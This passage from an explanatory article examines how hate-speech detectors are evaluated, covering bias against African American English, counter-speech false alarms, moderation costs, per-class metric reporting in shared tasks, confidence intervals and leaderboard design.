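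Even that rate is probably an overestimate. Hateful tweets were less than three percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones, so most of the removals may have had nothing to do with hate. Ambiguity doesn't explain the low rate, because tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had.

### False alarms on African American English

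In 2022, Twitter clearly removed too little hate speech. A platform that fixed this by deleting everything a sensitive detector flags would hurt some of the people it meant to protect.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language resembled African American English and from users whose language resembled that of white Americans. To separate the two groups, they used a language model that an earlier team had built from tweet locations and census data. For each group, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets each and averaged the share of tweets that received each label.

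| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's smaller set | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
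| | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

These figures are shares of tweets flagged, not false-alarm rates. Nobody had labeled the tweets for abuse, so the two groups could differ in how much abuse they post. But HateDay found that only about 0.5% of US tweets were hateful. If the share was similar here, about nine in ten of the "hate" labels that the Davidson-trained classifier gave to African American English were wrong, as were more than 95% of the Founta-trained classifier's. Even with so many false alarms, the two classifiers found only 53% and 42% of the hate speech in test tweets from their own datasets.

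Differences in vocabulary explain part of the gap. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a" was 15 times as common in the African American English tweets, and Black speakers typically use it innocuously. Among tweets that contained it, the gap reversed. The Davidson-trained classifier labeled 58% of those in African American English as hate speech, though they were mostly innocent, compared with 65% of the others. For a common sexist insult, the gap remained. The Founta-trained classifier labeled 7.4% of the African American English tweets that contained it as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others.

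The researchers suspect that the problem starts with data collection, because keyword searches pick up many tweets in African American English and annotators label them as offensive. Better annotators may not be enough, since anti-racism and feminist activists labeled Waseem's smaller set, and the classifier trained on it still called twice as many tweets in African American English sexist. But all five classifiers relied only on counts of words and short phrases, so current language models may behave differently.

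### Counter-speech

People who quote hate speech to condemn it run a similar risk. In HateDay, many of the harmless tweets with the highest hate scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, a user asked whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

Newer models seem to handle this better. On HateCheck's texts of this kind, the false alarm rate was 84% for Perspective and 16% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Even the lower rate could mean many wrongly flagged posts on a real site if such replies are common. Detectors are also often given a reply without the post it answers, and Tonneau and colleagues found high-scoring tweets that their annotators couldn't judge because they didn't have that post either.

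### Checking false alarms and reviewing flagged posts

These are good reasons not to maximize recall regardless of the consequences, but much weaker reasons to accept low recall, since a platform can measure its false alarms and doesn't have to delete every post it flags.

Measuring false alarms by group takes relatively few labels because harmless posts are plentiful. A thousand random posts in each dialect are enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 2%. To measure precision on racism, a platform needs to label only a sample of the posts it has flagged as racist, and likewise for sexism. With separate figures, it could automatically delete posts in a class where precision is high and send other flagged posts to moderators. Measuring recall takes many more labels, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, a thousand random posts contain about one racist post.

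Human review makes a low threshold less harmful, because a false alarm then takes some of a moderator's time instead of getting someone's post removed. Detectors rank posts well enough for this to be useful. In the 2026 Twitter study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, with three moderators checking each tweet at 100 tweets an hour. They ranked tweets by

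hate score × log(1 + engagement)

where engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, reviewers would have prevented about 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost 1.3% of the company's 2021 revenue. That is far below the UK's maximum fine of 10%, and the researchers conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money and not because of technical limits.

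I would trust the broad conclusion more than the 1.3%.

The simulation ranks tweets by their early engagement and then counts that engagement as prevented, although it happened before moderators saw the ranking. It also assumes that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they review, but the study's annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50).

The low cost also depends on counting engagement instead of posts. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 8.2% of revenue for English, about six times as much, because a few tweets get nearly all the attention. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes. The formula scores these at zero however hateful they are, so a threat that only its target has read would go to the bottom of the queue.

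## What evaluations report and what a full report contains

Research contests, called shared tasks, illustrate how the field scores its systems. The organizers release a dataset and choose the score used to rank teams' predictions for the same test posts.

Opitz read the organizers' papers for 42 classification contests from five years of SemEval, a large annual event in language processing. Ten papers (23.8%) gave a formula for their score. Five gave a sensible reason for choosing it, six gave a weak one, and 31 gave no reason or wrote something like "As is standard". (He puts the five at 10.9%, but 5 of 42 is 11.9%, and only that figure makes the three shares add up to 100%.)

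Macro F1 was the most common score, but it was sometimes hard to tell which of its two formulas the organizers meant. One team in a 2023 contest trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers averaged precision and recall across classes before computing F1.

### How the score changes the ranking

Opitz reanalyzed the 2017 tweet sentiment contest, which ranked 37 entries by macro recall. The table shows five of the top eight. The last column gives each system's recall on its worst class.

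| System | Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Lowest class recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (tied) | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 51.2 |
| B | 1 (tied) | 68.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 51.4 |
| C | 3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| E | 5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| H | 8 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 63.6 |

System E came fifth, but it has the highest accuracy, ties for the highest macro F1, and has the highest recall on its worst class. The two official winners rank lowest of the eight on that last measure because each mislabels almost half of one class.

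The averages differ only slightly, but rank seems to affect how much attention a system gets. Opitz counted 555 and 271 citations for the papers on the two winners, and no more than 30 for any of the other six.

### Contests since 2025

*Overview of BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on detecting hate speech in Bangla YouTube comments. The main task had six classes, and the organizers ranked teams by micro F1, which here equals accuracy. The contest's web page, BLP Workshop's *Bangla Multi-task Hatespeech Identification Shared Task*, says the organizers chose their metrics "considering imbalance across classes", but micro F1 gives rare classes little weight. Only 29 of the 10,200 test comments are sexist, so a system that finds all of them scores just 0.28 points more than one that finds none, if the two do equally well on the other comments. The top six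 teams are within 0.4 points of each other, or about 40 comments. The overview doesn't report results by class.

The team in sixth place did publish some. Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, give these counts for a model with a micro F1 of 72.3%:

| Class | Test comments | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | 4,781 | 83% |
| Profane | 709 | 540 | 76% |
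| Political hate | 1,220 | 750 | 61% |
| Sexism | 29 | 16 | 55% |
| Religious hate | 179 | 95 | 53% |
| Abusive | 2,312 | 1,196 | 52% |

Sexism, the second-largest class, has the lowest recall, as Hoque and colleagues note. Readers could not have inferred this from the class sizes.

SemEval-2026 Task 9, the contest on polarization, covered 22 languages and used macro F1. Its overview, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026), refers to a table with the share of each type of polarization that the systems found. Four figures from that table appear in the text, including 24% for gender and sexual polarization in Amharic and 83% in Chinese. The other figures are missing because the printed table shows how common each label is instead. In the printed table, the gender/sexual label applies to 1% of the Amharic posts and 17% of the Chinese ones. The Amharic test set therefore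 has only about 15 such posts.

One entry shows why a contest should report more than accuracy. *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) gives accuracy and micro F1 as 0.894 in Hausa, but recall on polarized posts as zero. The system apparently flagged nothing. In Italian, its recall was 0.14%, or about one polarized post in 729. Readers can see both failures because the paper reports recall for every language.

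EXIST 2025, the contest on sexism, is more carefully designed. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of official score and also reports F1. In the yes-or-no tasks, F1 is calculated only for the sexist class, so a high F1 on the non-sexist class can't raise it. The tasks on kinds of sexism use macro F1, which again doesn't show the score for each class.

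*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) also found that some papers on multi-label hate speech report scores for each label, while others average over labels or posts. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), another survey, warns that even macro averages can hide errors on minority language varieties, and calls for results by class and by language. Some teams already report results by class. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper from a contest on telling hate speech from reclaimed slurs, gives the formula for its macro average and tabulates precision, recall and F1 for both classes.

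### What to report

The most useful item in a full report is the confusion matrix, given in counts. Readers can use it to calculate nearly every other score and check the paper's own figures. For example, the correct labels in the Bangla table add up to 7,378, which is 72.33% of 10,200 and matches the reported micro F1. Percentages alone would not show that the figure for sexism is based on 29 comments.

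Readers can calculate precision, recall and support for each class from the confusion matrix, but most won't, so it helps to report them directly. It also helps to use standard metric names. The 2025 survey found a paper that reported recall for each label as "Detection Rate".

A report should give the exact formula for any average, including which classes it covers. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Macko, Debnath and Simko, 2026) reports an official macro F1 of 0.45 for types of polarization in English, but the team's own scores for the five types average 0.70. Most likely, the official score averages the F1 for detecting each label, while each of the team's own scores averages that F1 with the F1 for detecting the label's absence. In Hausa, the official score for six rhetorical tactics, such as dehumanization, is 0.00, while the team's own scores for them are all about 0.49. A system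 that never assigns a rare label would get these two results. By the same reasoning, the team's English score of 0.70 for the gender/sexual label corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.42 for detecting that label.

A printed formula also lets readers catch mistakes. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments in German newspapers, uses F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

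TP is the number of hateful posts found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of false alarms. The paper's formula has (1 + 2)², or 9, where the standard formula has 1 + 2², or 5. For the racism class in the 1,000-post example, that would raise the score from 0.23 to 0.35. The paper's reason for using F2 is still a good model. The newspapers' moderators review every comment anyway, so they can tolerate false alarms and mainly want the system to miss as little hate as possible.

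The report should name the class with the lowest recall and state that recall. This takes one line and would have prevented Hoque and colleagues' mistake about sexism.

It should also separate posts that the system misses entirely from those it puts in the wrong abusive class. Their model mislabeled 1,116 abusive comments. It called 682 of them harmless and gave the other 434 a different hate label, so a site that removes every kind of hate would still have caught those 434. Plaza and colleagues consider F1 less than ideal because it treats both mistakes alike. Their official score, ICM, is

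ICM = 2 × IC(s) + 2 × IC(g) − 3 × IC(s ∪ g)

where s is the set of labels the system gave, g is the correct set, and IC is information content, which is higher for rarer labels. A perfect answer scores IC(g). Two kinds of sexism share the parent class "sexist", so combining them adds less information than combining "sexist" with "not sexist", and the formula subtracts less. ICM is harder to interpret than two counts, however, and the counts are enough for most readers.

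A full report includes the decision thresholds and the data used to choose them. Naseem and colleagues write that most systems in their contest tuned thresholds by label or by language. Oguntade's Swahili score more than quadrupled after threshold tuning, so nobody could reproduce it without the thresholds. For a prompted language model, a full report also includes the wording of the prompt, which can also affect the score.

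Reports should give results by target group in the same detail as results by class, including the number of posts for each group, because recall for a whole class can hide a gap like the one for women on HateCheck.

Readers also need to know whether any author has posts in both the training and test data. EXIST avoids this overlap by including only one tweet per author and by splitting its TikTok videos so that no author appears in both sets. Researchers should also report how they handled disputed labels. In its standard evaluation, EXIST removes posts on which too few annotators agreed. This is reasonable, but recall on the remaining posts is probably higher than it would be on all of them.

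Finally, a report should state how common each class is likely to be where people will use the system, and what the precision would be at that prevalence. Otherwise readers may assume that precision in use will match precision on the test set.

### Uncertainty and the size of the test set

A recall of 20% means little without the number of posts behind it. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. If the system finds a share p of n posts, the 95% interval is

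[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a system finds 4 of 20 racist posts, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 8% to 42%. If it finds 40 of 200, the interval runs from 15% to 26%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a system finds none or all of the posts, because the interval then has zero width. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16% for 0 of 20 and from 84% to 100% for 20 of 20.

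On the Bangla data, the interval is 38% to 72% for sexism and 46% to 60% for religious hate, so the data can't show which of the two the model detects better.

To choose the size of a test set, developers can start from the margin of error they will accept. For a margin of h, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

posts of the class. The number is largest when recall is 50%, so that is the safe assumption.

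| Margin of error | Posts of the class needed | Random posts to label at 2% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 4,800 | 96,000 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 19,200 | 384,000 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 53,000 | 1,067,000 |

Few teams can label 96,000 posts, so teams usually add extra examples of the rare class. This works for recall because recall depends only on posts in that class. Suppose the developers in the 1,000-post example add 180 racist posts and the program finds 36 of them. Recall is still 20%, with the narrower interval. But precision on racism rises from 4 of 8 (50%) to 40 of 44 (91%), even though the program hasn't changed. The developers should calculate precision from the original sample, or from recall, the false-alarm rate and the expected prevalence.

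The extra posts must resemble the racist posts the system will process, so developers shouldn't find them with a keyword list or the detector itself.

Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately takes fewer labels. Say a detector flags 2,000 of a million posts. Moderators label 500 of the flagged posts and find 250 racist ones, which suggests about 1,000 among all 2,000 flagged. They also label 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged posts and find 10 racist ones, which suggests about 1,000 more. Recall is then about 50%, estimated from 10,500 labels. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 10 unflagged posts. Chance could easily have made that number 5 or 18, so the plausible range for recall is roughly 35% to 68%.

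All these intervals assume that the posts are independent. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 cases for a claim about new people. Nearly all the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data come from one account. A Wilson interval based on all 1,972 of them would extend only about two points on either side, but it would give almost no information about recall on tweets by someone else. The spread of scores across cross-validation folds cannot replace an interval either, because the folds share most of their training data.

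Scores also vary between training runs. Harbecke and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the mean and standard deviation, so readers can see whether a gap in scores is larger than the usual difference between runs.

When two programs label the same posts, only the posts on which they disagree help to decide which is better. If one program finds 4 of 20 racist posts and another finds none, they disagree on four posts, all in favor of the first. If the programs were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same one with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The 20-point difference in recall is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. Significance would take six disagreements, all favoring one program.

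### A report on the 1,000 posts

For the original program in the 1,000-post example, most of the report fits in one table. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| True class | Posts | Labeled "neither" | Labeled "sexism" | Labeled "racism" | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 880 | 862 | 14 | 4 | 98% (97–99) | 96% (95–97) |
| Sexism | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% (71–87) | 83% (75–89) |
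| Racism | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20% (8–42) | 50% (22–78) |

The rest takes a few more lines. The entries on target groups, authors and expected use are invented, like the example itself.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.946 |
| Macro F1 (mean of the three class F1 scores) | 0.691 |
| Lowest class recall | racism, 20% |
| Racist posts missed entirely / given the wrong abuse label | 14 / 2 |
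| Sexist posts missed entirely / given the wrong abuse label | 20 / 0 |
| Decision rule | class with the highest score, no tuned thresholds |
| Racist posts labeled as racism, by target group | Black people 3 of 9, Muslims 1 of 7, others 0 of 4 |
| Authors | no author in both training and test data |
| Expected use | 0.1% of posts racist, so precision on racism would be about 5% |

The target-group line is too thin to support any comparison between groups, and the counts make that obvious.

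### Leaderboards

Contest organizers have to rank entries, and so do developers who choose between 30 models. A table of class results doesn't produce a ranking, but an average isn't the only way to get one.

Organizers can instead set a minimum recall for every class. They drop any system that falls below it on any class and rank the rest by whatever score they prefer. In the 2017 sentiment contest, all the top eight systems pass a minimum of 50%, and A and B still win. At 55%, both drop out and C wins on macro recall. At 60%, only E and H are left, and E wins. Organizers have to publish the minimum before anyone submits, or they could choose the winner by adjusting it.

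A single minimum recall for all classes may also allow too many false alarms. The broad program from the 1,000-post example has a recall of at least 80% on every class, yet five out of six posts it labels racist are harmless. A higher minimum for the harmless class, or an additional minimum for precision, would exclude this program.

A minimum recall is less reliable for very small classes. With only 29 sexist comments, a system whose true recall is exactly 50% has an even chance of passing a 50% minimum. Organizers could require the lower end of the Wilson interval to reach the minimum, so a system would have to find 20 of the 29. This would make lucky passes less likely but would also fail some good systems, so collecting more sexist comments is the better solution.

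The geometric mean of the class recalls falls sharply when one recall is low, so there is no need to pick a cutoff. In the sentiment contest, A, C and E tie at 66.8 and B scores 66.5. The measure has the same weakness with tiny classes, and developers will aim for any score that decides a contest. Harbecke and colleagues note that developers can set the class weights in training to suit whichever average the organizers use.

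Opitz suggests choosing several well-motivated scores and naming several winners, or averaging the scores if there can be only one winner. Joint winners would suit the Bangla contest, where first and second place differ by 17 comments out of 10,200.

However they rank teams, organizers can publish results for each class alongside the ranking with little extra work, because they already have every team's predictions and the correct labels. They can also release the predictions, as the organizers of the 2017 contest did, which allowed Opitz to recalculate that contest's ranking.
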